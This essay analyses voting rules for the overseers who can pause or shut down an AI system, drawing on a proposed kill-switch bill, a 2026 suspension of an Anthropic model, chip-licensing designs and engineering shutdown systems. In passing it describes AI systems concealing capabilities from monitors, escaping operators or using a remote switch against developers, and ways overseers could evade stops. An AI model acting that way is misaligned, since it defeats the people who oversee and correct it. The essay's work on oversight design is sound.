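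The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would add the Secretary of Homeland Security to those who can stop a system. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends.

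Adding the Secretary makes a stop harder to block, because an attacker who had captured the developer would also have to keep the Secretary from ordering one. But the developer would still have to carry out the order and, before that, would have up to 15 days to report an incident.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is clear about who decides, and it calls for a response proportionate to the incident, which could mean suspending certain users or shutting down the whole system.

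The grounds for a shutdown are less clear. The Secretary could act after finding that an AI system had concealed a capability from a monitoring mechanism, or that a "loss-of-control scenario" had occurred. That term covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if it harms nobody. Read literally, the definition would let a hostile Secretary shut down a system over a trivial fault.

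In other respects the grounds are narrow. They exclude incidents during structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to that intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. The Secretary could also act only after an incident had occurred, which fits poorly with the argument from irreversibility unless a lesser incident, such as concealment, comes before the serious one.

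### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 shows what happens when one authority stops a widely used system and others dispute the need. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived on June 12 and gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had supplied only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

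But a senior government official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls. Outsiders had trouble judging between the two accounts, partly because the government had not made the order public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A more critical article from CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, pointed out that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the shutdown came within 24 hours of another company's complaint.

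The dispute shows that people can know exactly who stopped a system and still be unable to tell whether the reason was good. According to War on the Rocks, the problem was the lack of any trusted, standard process for evaluating the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. The dispute doesn't show that anyone in the government was corrupt, or that the stop was needless.

The stop was reversible. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, having let a few approved organizations back onto Mythos 5 the week before, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported. Whoever can stop a system and keep it stopped can set terms for its return, and while an honest overseer might use that power to get a flaw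 fixed, a corrupted one could demand almost anything.

### Rogue overseers and extortion

Under the any-one rule, a single rogue overseer can stop the service or demand payment for not stopping it. How much the overseer can demand depends on how long the others would need to recover. If an outage costs *C* dollars a day and lasts *D* days, those who would bear the loss might pay up to *C* × *D* to avoid it. At $10 million a day, an overseer whose key the others could cancel in two days could demand up to $20 million. If recovery took 18 days, the limit would be $180 million.

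Aarne and Petrie let a majority of approvers extend the rules on their chips so that no single approver can hold the system "hostage". They concede that this does not entirely remove the problem, because if there are only three approvers, two could join forces to make demands of the third.

Defenders of the any-one rule can reply that users notice a forced stop immediately, and that the signed order shows the other overseers which key to cancel before they restart the system. An extortionist who carries out the threat therefore loses the means of repeating it, whereas a bribed overseer who stays silent can do so again.

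Each part of this reply has a weakness. A signature shows which key was used but not who used it, so a thief who has copied the key may remain unknown and leave the real overseer under suspicion. A rogue overseer can also claim to have seen a danger, and might keep the key for some time if the excuse is plausible. After the June order, even experts with no stake in the outcome could not agree on whether the government's reason was adequate.

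A wrongful stop does limited damage only if someone else can reverse it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court. A corrupted Secretary could keep a system down at least until a court intervened.

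Competition can make the effects of even a short stop hard to undo. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. By refusing to sign new rules, it could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. The others might get theirs running again in a few weeks but never recover their lead.

### Services that people cannot do without

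The reply fails altogether when lives depend on the service from minute to minute. If hospitals use the system to monitor patients, or a utility uses it to balance a power grid, people may die during the outage. The harm from a needless stop, *N* in the comparison above, is then as irreversible as the harm from a missed one, and it may be large enough to favor a higher threshold.

Critch and Krueger compare shutting down many AI agents at once to every doctor in a hospital taking the same sick day. It is fairly safe for one doctor to be absent, but not for all of them. Stopping only some of the agents can be dangerous too. They write that a shutdown that removes the air traffic controllers should also remove the pilots.

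The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* goes further and argues that requiring kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring the Secretary, when setting the technical requirements, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as measures short of a shutdown, such as moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A backup would help only if it was ready before the stop, and an earlier version would do little good if it had the same flaw.

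Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing the chips by use. The veto would apply to chips used for AI research and development, while chips running deployed services, particularly critical ones, would follow a permanent set of basic rules. A hospital's system could then keep running, but nobody could use its chips to develop more powerful AI. Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

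If that separation worked, the any-one rule would suit research and training best. Stopping a training run for a week delays its developer and costs it money, but does not interrupt medical care or electricity. The case for letting one overseer indefinitely shut down a service already in critical use is much weaker, though the same arguments may still support letting one overseer order a short pause that others must confirm.

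## The case for requiring every overseer to agree to a stop

The argument for unanimity is that no single party should be able to use the stop switch as a weapon. If one vote were enough, a government could switch off the AI systems that run a rival's ports and banks just before a conflict, and a company could halt a competitor's service in the week of a product launch. In the case for the any-one rule, a needless stop is mainly a mistake that somebody can reverse, but these attackers would want the stop for its own sake. Under unanimity, they would need the vote of every overseer, including the intended victim if the victim is one of them.

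The error rates assumed earlier show how much depends on what the attacker wants. With five honest overseers, moving from a majority rule to unanimity lowers the chance of a needless stop by 0.116 percentage points and raises the chance of a missed one by 61.4 points. Unanimity therefore does less harm on average when

(1 − *p*) × 0.00116 × *N* > *p* × 0.614 × *M*

where *p* is again the probability of danger, *N* the harm from a needless stop and *M* the harm from a missed one. If the system is dangerous on one occasion in a hundred, a needless stop has to be more than about 5 times as bad as a missed one. If one of the five always orders a stop, the figure falls to about 0.4, so unanimity is the better rule even when the two errors are equally bad. If one of the five never orders a stop, it rises to about 17.

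### Who could switch off whose computers

Countries that depend on foreign computers are the most afraid of a stop being used as a weapon. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware and concludes that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political. Whoever held that power would have leverage over every country that imports the chips, and many states would refuse to accept this.

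A switch built for safety can easily be used for other purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that need periodic licenses, so that governments or international bodies could pause dangerous AI development. But the issuer could withhold a license because a chip had moved to a prohibited country or come under new export controls. In neither case would anyone have to show that the system running on the chip is dangerous. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order cutting off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models likewise combined a safety claim with a distinction by nationality.

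Ansari also describes domestic dangers, in which established AI companies might capture the body that controls access to computing and use it against competitors, or a government might suppress academic and open-source research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that hackers, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use a remote switch to attack computing infrastructure.

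Buyers may avoid chips that a foreign power can turn off. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited American experts as saying that the technology for both was mature (China Daily, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and argued that such switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

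American industry groups make the same argument against the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. In November 2026 the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defense legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Writing for a technology trade group, Flynn argues in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the bill would push countries that should be core customers toward suppliers outside the United States. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy counters that the Senate version tells two departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, which the center considers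 a kill switch in effect. The dispute suggests that even a proposed study can raise suspicion of a kill switch.

The commercial evidence is weak so far. The warnings about lost customers come from companies that sell chips, and the Chinese summons shows distrust, not a refusal to buy. The political objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on sales forecasts. A state that expects an agreement to let a rival shut down systems its economy depends on has good reason to stay out, and an agreement without the major powers could not stop their systems.

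### A license from any one state

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to reassure such states. Their proposed technology, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), could require each AI chip to hold a current operating license. If only the chip's home government could issue licenses, that government would gain considerable power over individual users. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. Disabling a chip would then require all of those states to refuse a license, which makes this a unanimity rule for stopping.

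Suppose the United States, China and the European Union could each issue licenses. If the United States refused to license a data center in Brazil, the owner could apply to China or the European Union. The chips would stop only if all three refused. They might do so if the owner were a terrorist group or if the system had clearly escaped everyone's control, but they would be much less likely to agree to punish Brazil over a trade dispute.

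*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chip could check a license of the kind Petrie describes when there is a single issuer. The chip verifies the issuer's signature with a key stored in memory that the chip's owner cannot alter, and confirms that the license carries the chip's identification number. To prevent the reuse of old licenses, it also rejects any license with a serial number lower than the last one it accepted.

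With several issuers, each chip would need to store a key and keep a separate serial count for each state. If all the states shared one count, a hostile state could issue a license with an enormous serial number. Any chip that accepted it would then reject the other states' licenses, and the hostile state could disable the chip by issuing no more of its own. The design is meant to prevent any one state from doing this alone.

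The same could happen through a hidden flaw in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the licensing mechanism might build in a way to restrict another bloc's chips. They favor joint design, with a detailed justification for every choice, to make such sabotage harder. O'Gara and colleagues treat licensing by several parties as an open question. Ansari found that schemes requiring several jurisdictions to agree before disabling a chip existed only as concepts.

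Aarne and Petrie give another reason to expect major states to insist on a veto. Under a voting system, a large enough group of states could adopt rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival, perhaps to force that rival to share its technology. A major state would therefore try to negotiate terms under which no rule could pass without its signature. They are discussing changes to the rules that chips enforce, but a state that feared hostile rules would presumably fear a hostile shutdown even more.

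### What the nuclear precedent supports

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a dangerous technology that no one should be able to use alone. Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable without authorized codes. They say several authorized people must take part in unlocking a weapon, which reduces the risk of error or malice. Ansari refers to the related two-person rule, under which nobody may perform a critical act alone.

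Sastry and colleagues use the comparison to support shared control over what they call the "start switch" for risky AI training. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body might each hold a share of that control, and AI chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

Both nuclear safeguards control the start of a dangerous act. If one of the people needed to unlock a weapon refuses, falls ill or takes a bribe to do nothing, the weapon stays locked. Where the dangerous act is running an AI system, the same logic requires every overseer's consent to run it, as the start switch would. Any one overseer could then stop the system by refusing. When the danger comes from the AI system, the nuclear precedent therefore supports the any-one rule for stopping rather than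 requiring everyone to agree to a stop.

Defenders of unanimity can reply that a shutdown is sometimes the dangerous act. Turning off every AI chip in a country whose hospitals and power grid depend on them could kill many people, so they can argue that the two-person rule should apply to the off switch. This is a good reply, but it means the two-person rule can't settle the choice between quorum and unanimity. The rule requires joint consent to any act that could cause a disaster, and if a system is both dangerous and indispensable, either running it or stopping it could cause one. Nuclear weapons pose less of a dilemma because, deterrence aside, keeping one locked for another day harms nobody.

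Sastry and colleagues say that requiring everyone's signature makes it harder for one party to impose a huge risk on everyone else, but may give enormous power to each party that can refuse. They were discussing vetoes over AI training. When the vote is on whether to stop a system, one party's veto keeps the system running.

### One overseer can protect a dangerous system

The main objection to unanimity is that one corrupted overseer can keep a dangerous system running by staying silent. In the licensing design, an attacker may not need to corrupt anyone, because in practice the design can stop only systems that no licensing state wants to protect. If China or the United States were running the dangerous system, that state could license its own chips no matter how alarmed the other states were. It could also license the chips of a favored company or ally.

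Aarne and Petrie describe a similar problem with letting one state extend the life of existing rules. If new evidence of danger led all the states to sign stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. A state could also claim that some of its chips had gone missing and run them at a hidden site. Aarne and Petrie suggest that denying licenses to missing chips could help restore confidence, but that would not work if the state that hid the chips could license them itself.

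Unanimity can fail even when every overseer is honest. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every approver must sign a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks decides how much risk the system tolerates. The same applies when every overseer must agree to a stop. Suppose five overseers agree on the probability that the system is dangerous but would order a stop at different probabilities: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If any one overseer can order a stop, the system stops once the probability reaches 5%. Under majority rule it stops at 20%, and under unanimity only at 80%.

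Adding overseers tends to make this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually high threshold. If thresholds were spread evenly and independently between 0% and 100%, the highest of *n* would average *n*/(*n* + 1), or 75% for three overseers and 83% for five. Real overseers' thresholds might be much closer together, but a stop would still depend on the highest one.

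Honest overseers who are also rivals may have trouble persuading one another. Sastry and colleagues note that people with votes or vetoes over a training run need to know its relevant features, some of which may be commercially sensitive. A state that discovered a danger by spying might be unwilling to show a rival its evidence. The need to persuade everyone protects against orders based on undisclosed claims, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but it also delays such orders when the claims are true.

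### What the replies concede

Defenders of unanimity can answer that a blocked vote leaves other ways to intervene. A cloud company can cut off a customer, a government can seize equipment, and other states can impose sanctions. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states, has no power to disable a facility remotely. Aarne and Petrie also consider agreements that rely on verification, where states that detect a violation retaliate or drop their own commitments.

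They use a simple model to estimate when the threat of renewed competition would deter a state from cheating. Cooperation has a value of 1, winning an AI race has a value of *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first state to cheat wins any race that does not with probability *q*, cheating doesn't pay when

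*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, a state should keep to the agreement unless cheating first gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. With *W* = 2, a chance of about 56% is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

If this reply is right, protection from a dangerous system comes largely from something other than the vote. Retaliation may deter a government that weighs the consequences, but it cannot deter an AI system that has already escaped its operators. If a single cloud company or government can stop the system by other means, it already has much of the power that unanimity was supposed to deny it.

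A narrow list of members reduces the problem without removing it. If all overseers are honest and have the error rates used earlier, cutting their number from five to three lowers unanimity's chance of missing a dangerous incident from 67% to 49%. If each overseer has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. But one corrupt overseer can still block every stop, and an attacker who wants to force a stop now needs three votes instead of five.

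A short list also protects fewer parties. The three licensing states could agree among themselves to disable the chips of any country that has no vote. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one collective signature, which would protect them as a group. It would also add another party that could block a stop, and the bloc would need its own rule for deciding when to sign.

The most limited version of the case would require unanimity only for the most drastic stops, such as permanently disabling chips or shutting down all of a country's AI at once. Milder measures, such as suspending one system or slowing its chips, would need fewer overseers to agree. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips might always allow computation on small clusters, and that approval for certain uses, such as running models already confirmed to be safe, could be irrevocable. Guarantees like these would limit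 the damage from a hostile order under any voting rule.

This version best addresses the fear that a shutdown order could be used as a weapon, because it requires the most agreement for the order that could do the most harm. But it gives up unanimity as the ordinary rule for stopping a dangerous system. The line between drastic and mild orders would need careful drafting, since a few overseers could still use a suspension as a weapon if they could renew it every week. And if shutting down all of a country's AI were the only way to end a danger, a single corrupt overseer could still block the shutdown.

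## The case for a majority or supermajority

With five overseers, only shutdown thresholds of 2, 3 or 4 votes prevent a single corrupted overseer from either forcing or blocking a shutdown, and only a simple majority of 3 prevents two from doing so. A middle threshold is the natural choice when nobody can predict which of these an attacker will attempt.

Overseers can also adjust a middle threshold according to which error does more harm. They can lower it to 2 of 5 if missed stops are the greater worry, or raise it to a supermajority of 4 of 5 if needless stops are. A short calculation shows how much the harms must differ before a change is worthwhile.

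### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each overseer is corrupt with probability *r*, independently of the others. Corrupt overseers all order a stop when the system is safe and stay silent when it is dangerous. Honest overseers never make mistakes.

Let *R* be the expected cost of missed stops relative to needless ones. It depends on how often each occasion arises as well as on how much harm each error does:

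*R* = (*p* × *M*) / ((1 − *p*) × *N*)

As before, *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, *M* the harm from a missed stop and *N* the harm from a needless one. If *p* = 0.01, *R* = 1 means a missed stop does 99 times as much harm as a needless one.

Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 changes the result in only two situations. If the system is safe and exactly *k* overseers are corrupt, the higher threshold prevents a needless stop. If the system is dangerous and exactly *n* − *k* are corrupt, the *k* honest orders are no longer enough, and the higher threshold causes a missed stop. Raising the threshold therefore pays only if

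*R* × P(*n* − *k* corrupt) < P(*k* corrupt)

There are as many ways to choose *k* overseers from *n* as to choose *n* − *k*, so those numbers cancel, leaving

*R* × *r*^(*n* − *k*) × (1 − *r*)^*k* < *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

which simplifies to

*R* < ((1 − *r*)/*r*)^(*n* − 2*k*)

With five overseers and *r* = 0.02, (1 − *r*)/*r* is 49. Raising the quorum from 1 to 2 is worthwhile if *R* is below 49³, or 117,649. Raising it from 2 to 3 is worthwhile if *R* is below 49, and raising it from 3 to 4 is worthwhile if *R* is below 1/49.

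| Stop threshold | Chance that enough overseers are corrupt to force | Chance that enough are corrupt to block | Best when *R* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.0000003% | above 117,649 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.00008% | 49 to 117,649 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% | 1/49 to 49 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 0.38% | 1/117,649 to 1/49 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% | below 1/117,649 |

The any-one rule is best only if missed stops are expected to do more than 117,649 times as much harm as needless ones. A threat to humanity's survival could put *R* that high. But if *R* is above 49⁵, or about 282 million, then by the same reasoning it is better never to switch the system on.

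If danger is rare, a supermajority can be the best rule even when the two errors are equally harmful. If the system is dangerous on one occasion in 10,000 and *M* equals *N*, *R* is about 1/10,000 and the best threshold is 4 of 5. If a missed stop is a thousand times as harmful as an unnecessary one, *R* rises to about 0.1 and a majority is best.

The calculation is a special case of a result that Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived for relay circuits, safety monitors and committees. With equal chances of corruption in both directions, Sah's formula gives the best threshold as

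*n*/2 − ln *R* / (2 × ln((1 − *r*)/*r*))

rounded up to a whole number. The second term does not contain *n*, so unequal costs move the threshold by a fixed number of votes however large the board is. With *R* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.02, the figure before rounding is always about 0.9 votes below half. That changes 3 of 5 to 2 of 5, but on a board of 101 it only changes 51 to 50.

The result is more sensitive to how trustworthy the overseers are. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a majority of five is best only for *R* between 1/9 and 9. The formula also fails if one event can corrupt several overseers at once, since the chances in the table would then be far too low.

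Counting votes may not be the best way to combine them. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* identifies conditions under which a *k*-of-*n* rule is better than every other arrangement of relays or jurors. The simplest case is equally reliable, independent overseers, because only the number of shutdown orders matters, not who gave them. If the regulator were much harder to corrupt than the others, giving its vote more weight could work better.

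### Two out of three in industrial plants

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems face the same choice, and they often install three sensors and shut the plant down when two report danger. The usual formulas show why. Let *λ* be the rate at which a sensor silently stops working, *τ* the time between tests that would reveal the failure, *s* the rate at which a sensor raises false alarms, and *D* the time to repair a sensor after a false alarm.

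| Voting rule | Average chance of failing to shut down when needed | Rate of needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | (*λτ*)²/3 | 2*s* |
| Two out of two | *λτ* | 2*s*²*D* |
| Two out of three | (*λτ*)² | 6*s*²*D* |

The middle column comes from *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of course notes. At time *t* after a test, a sensor has failed with probability about *λt*. One-out-of-two voting misses a danger only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (*λt*)², and averaging this over the interval *τ* between tests gives (*λτ*)²/3. Two-out-of-three voting misses a danger if any two of the three sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so the figure is three times as large.

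The last column follows Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020). With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can shut the plant down by mistake. With two-out-of-three voting, any of the three sensors can raise the first false alarm, but the plant shuts down only if one of the other two also raises one before the first sensor is repaired. This gives a rate of 3*s* × 2*sD*, or 6*s*²*D*.

Suppose each sensor silently fails once a century and raises a false alarm once a decade, engineers test it every year, and a repair takes about four days. One-out-of-two voting then misses one danger in 30,000 but shuts the plant down needlessly every five years. Two-out-of-two voting causes a needless shutdown once in 5,000 years but misses one danger in 100. Two-out-of-three voting misses one danger in 10,000 and causes a needless shutdown about once in 1,700 years. On each measure, it is about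 three times worse than the better two-sensor rule and at least a hundred times better than the other.

These formulas leave out failures with a shared cause. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas, taken from an international safety standard, that add a separate term for these failures and also distinguish failures that the equipment detects by itself. The part for independent failures is still three times as large for two out of three as for one out of two.

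Ye adds that operators who lose trust in a system that often stops the plant needlessly may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, and that each unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. Needless shutdowns can therefore cause necessary ones to be missed, an effect that the formula for *k* leaves out. A related standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless shutdowns. Sometimes the shutdown itself is the hazard, and Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving.

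A plant can also use different rules for detecting danger and for acting on it. In Ye's main example, two of three pressure sensors must report danger, but either of two valves can shut off the flow. The AI service could require three overseers to order a stop and then send the order to two independent switches, either of which could cut the service off. That would guard against a broken switch without letting fewer overseers order a stop.

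The comparison between sensors and people is weakest on testing. The two-out-of-three formula contains (*λτ*)², so testing sensors twice as often halves *τ* and cuts missed dangers by three-quarters. Regular drills would also reveal an overseer who had lost a key or could not be reached, but a bribed overseer could pass every drill and still stay silent in an emergency.

### Three of seven officers

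Thresholds among people also work in practice, at least for routine tasks. The internet's domain name system translates names such as website addresses into the numbers computers use, and a master key at its root lets computers check that the answers are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to take part before anyone can activate the equipment that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organizations, and none may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the bodies that run the root.

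Each officer brings a physical key to a scheduled ceremony. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the key opens a safe deposit box containing credentials needed for the signing. The officers also watch the ceremony and report on it to the wider internet community. *DNSSEC Information* listed the sixty-second ceremony for August 12, 2026, when participants were to sign keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old signing devices. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs.

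Three of seven is less than a majority. An attacker must corrupt three officers to meet the threshold for misusing the key but five to prevent its use, so the arrangement protects better against absence than against conspiracy. That makes sense if other safeguards, such as witnesses and published logs, make misuse harder.

Bitcoin owners use similar thresholds to protect their money. A low threshold helps thieves, while a high one may lock out an owner who has lost some keys. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, report that 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 schemes are common. They calculate that the best threshold rises as keys become harder to steal or lose. Their model treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because both require two-thirds of the keys, but a 2-of-3 scheme withstands one theft or one loss, while a 4-of-6 scheme withstands three thefts or two losses.

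Both examples show that people can operate a threshold scheme, but not how well one works when the participants disagree. The Crypto Officers follow a published script on a date set in advance, whereas AI overseers might have an hour to judge disputed evidence while the developer insists that nothing is wrong.

### Coalitions against a minority

Under a majority rule, any three of the five overseers can stop the service to harm the other two. For example, the data-center company, the regulator and the evaluator could threaten to stop the service unless the developer shared its technology. Nobody would need to bribe or threaten them, since they might have a common interest.

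Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist such an arrangement, as noted in the case for unanimity. They are discussing votes on new rules for AI chips, in which states could hold different numbers of votes and some large companies might also have a vote. A major state would want enough votes to block a proposal alone. With *n* votes in total and a threshold of *k*, Aarne and Petrie put that number at *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1. For example, with nine votes in total and a threshold of six, a state needs four votes to block a rule, because if it had only three, the other six could pass it.

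If the vote were on stopping a system, a state with four of the nine votes could also keep a dangerous one running. An attacker who captured that government could block every shutdown, just as under unanimity. Satisfying the major states would therefore remove much of the protection that a middle threshold offers.

A supermajority partly answers the objection. If a stop requires 3 of 5 overseers, a targeted overseer needs two allies to block a hostile stop. If it requires 4 of 5, one ally is enough. Under the any-one rule, no number of allies would help. The objection therefore favors unanimity over a majority, and a majority over the any-one rule.

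Aarne and Petrie also present the opposite view, that a large group's power over a single state might be desirable because it limits how much power any one state can gather. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them the others would act against. This argument is more persuasive to middle powers than to the country with the most AI computing power, which can guess that it would be the target.

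Another option is to limit what a coalition can take away. The fallback to permanent basic rules, described earlier, would let a state that rejected the group's new rules keep its ordinary services running. Aarne and Petrie think this would make voting more acceptable, but they think major states would still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. They also consider banning future rules that disadvantage particular states, but find it hard to define the ban precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

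These replies do not overcome the objection when the overseers are rival great powers. The objection is weaker for a board within one country, where a court could review a shutdown and punish a coalition that had abused its votes. But the court would need evidence of the coalition's motive, and the coalition could hide its motive behind a plausible safety concern.

### When nobody knows the relative cost

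The formula requires a value for *R*, and nobody has measured one for an advanced AI system. Existing records are of limited help. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. That suggests missed stops are common, but the incidents leave out the occasions when a system was safe, so they cannot show how often danger arises. In some of the incidents, nobody had the authority or technical means to stop the system, so no voting rule would have helped.

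*R* also depends on the kind of stop. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that disconnecting a whole data center may do more collateral damage than disconnecting one chip. If disconnecting the data center did 100 times as much harm, *R* could fall from 500 to 5, and the best threshold would rise from 2 of 5 to 3 of 5.

But choosing a threshold does not require an exact value of *R*. In the table for *r* = 0.02, each middle threshold is best across a 2,401-fold range of *R*. Overseers who disagreed about whether *R* was 100 or 100,000 could still agree on a threshold of 2 of 5.

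In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) recommend handling uncertain costs by finding the best threshold at each point in the plausible range and checking how often it changes. Their committees vote to approve something, so a strict approval rule corresponds to a low stop threshold.

Li and Hai also tested whether setting the threshold by how serious each kind of error is improves decisions. Twenty-eight language models cast 174,384 votes on tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates from half the items and compared rules on the other half, using several ratios for how serious the two errors were. Setting the threshold this way reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority, even when the calculation ignored the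 models' tendency to make the same mistakes. The models had no reason to cheat, so the experiment supports adjusting the threshold for honest error but does not test whether this works against corruption.

If the plausible range crosses a boundary, the choice can depend on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose *R* could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, again with *r* = 0.02. A majority is best when *R* is 10, and 2 of 5 is best when *R* is 1,000. Wrongly choosing a majority when *R* is 1,000 does about 24 times as much harm as wrongly choosing 2 of 5 when *R* is 10, so the lower threshold is the more cautious choice.

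### Room for honest mistakes

If two members of a five-member majority board are corrupted, the board has no room for an honest mistake. One remedy is to add overseers. To withstand *f* corrupted overseers and *e* honest mistakes at the same time, a board needs at least 2(*f* + *e*) + 1 members, so seven overseers with a threshold of four can withstand two corrupted members and one mistake. With two members corrupted and the honest-error rates used earlier, moving from five overseers to seven cuts the chance of a needless stop from 14% to 2.3%. The chance of a missed stop falls from 49% but is still 26%.

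Another remedy is to include mistakes when choosing *k*. Sah's general formula allows an overseer to err more often in one direction than the other. Let *u* be the probability that an overseer orders a needless stop and *v* the probability that an overseer fails to order a needed one. The best threshold is then

(*n* × ln((1 − *u*)/*v*) − ln *R*) / (ln((1 − *v*)/*u*) + ln((1 − *u*)/*v*))

rounded up. Suppose each overseer has a 2% chance of being corrupt, and honest overseers raise false alarms 5% of the time and overlook dangers 20% of the time. Then *u* is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.069, and *v* is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2, or 0.216.

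With five overseers, a majority is now best only for *R* between about 1/79 and 0.6, and 2 of 5 is best between about 0.6 and 30. The any-one rule is best from about 30 to 1,500, whereas before it became best only above 117,649. Above about 1,500, the system should stay off. The lower thresholds compensate for overseers who overlook dangers more often than they raise false alarms. The ranges are also much narrower than when honest overseers never erred, so uncertainty about *R* matters more.

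With five honest overseers and the same error rates, the any-one rule does less harm than a majority once *R* exceeds 3.9, but requiring two of the five does less harm than either until *R* reaches about 32. Requiring two is therefore better in many of the situations where letting one overseer act alone seemed best.

Better evidence or training could restore the case for a majority. If honest overseers missed dangers only 5% of the time, the same rate at which they raised false alarms, a 3-of-5 rule would be best for *R* between about 1/13 and 13.

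## The case for separate rules to pause, continue and restart

With a single stop threshold, making it harder to force a stop makes it easier to block one, and vice versa. But stopping a system usually involves several decisions, and each can have its own threshold. Somebody halts the service, the overseers investigate, and later they either keep it off or turn it back on. Stopping a safe service for a few hours usually does much less harm than stopping it for a month, so one overseer might be able to order a short pause, while a long one requires a majority.

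### A staged rule for the five overseers

Suppose the five overseers adopt these rules:

- Any one overseer can pause the service for up to 24 hours, but must then wait until 30 days after that pause began before using the power again.
- Three overseers can turn a pause into a longer stop, for as long as their order specifies.
- Three overseers can restart the service early, ending either a pause or a longer stop.
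- If nobody acts, the service restarts when the pause runs out.

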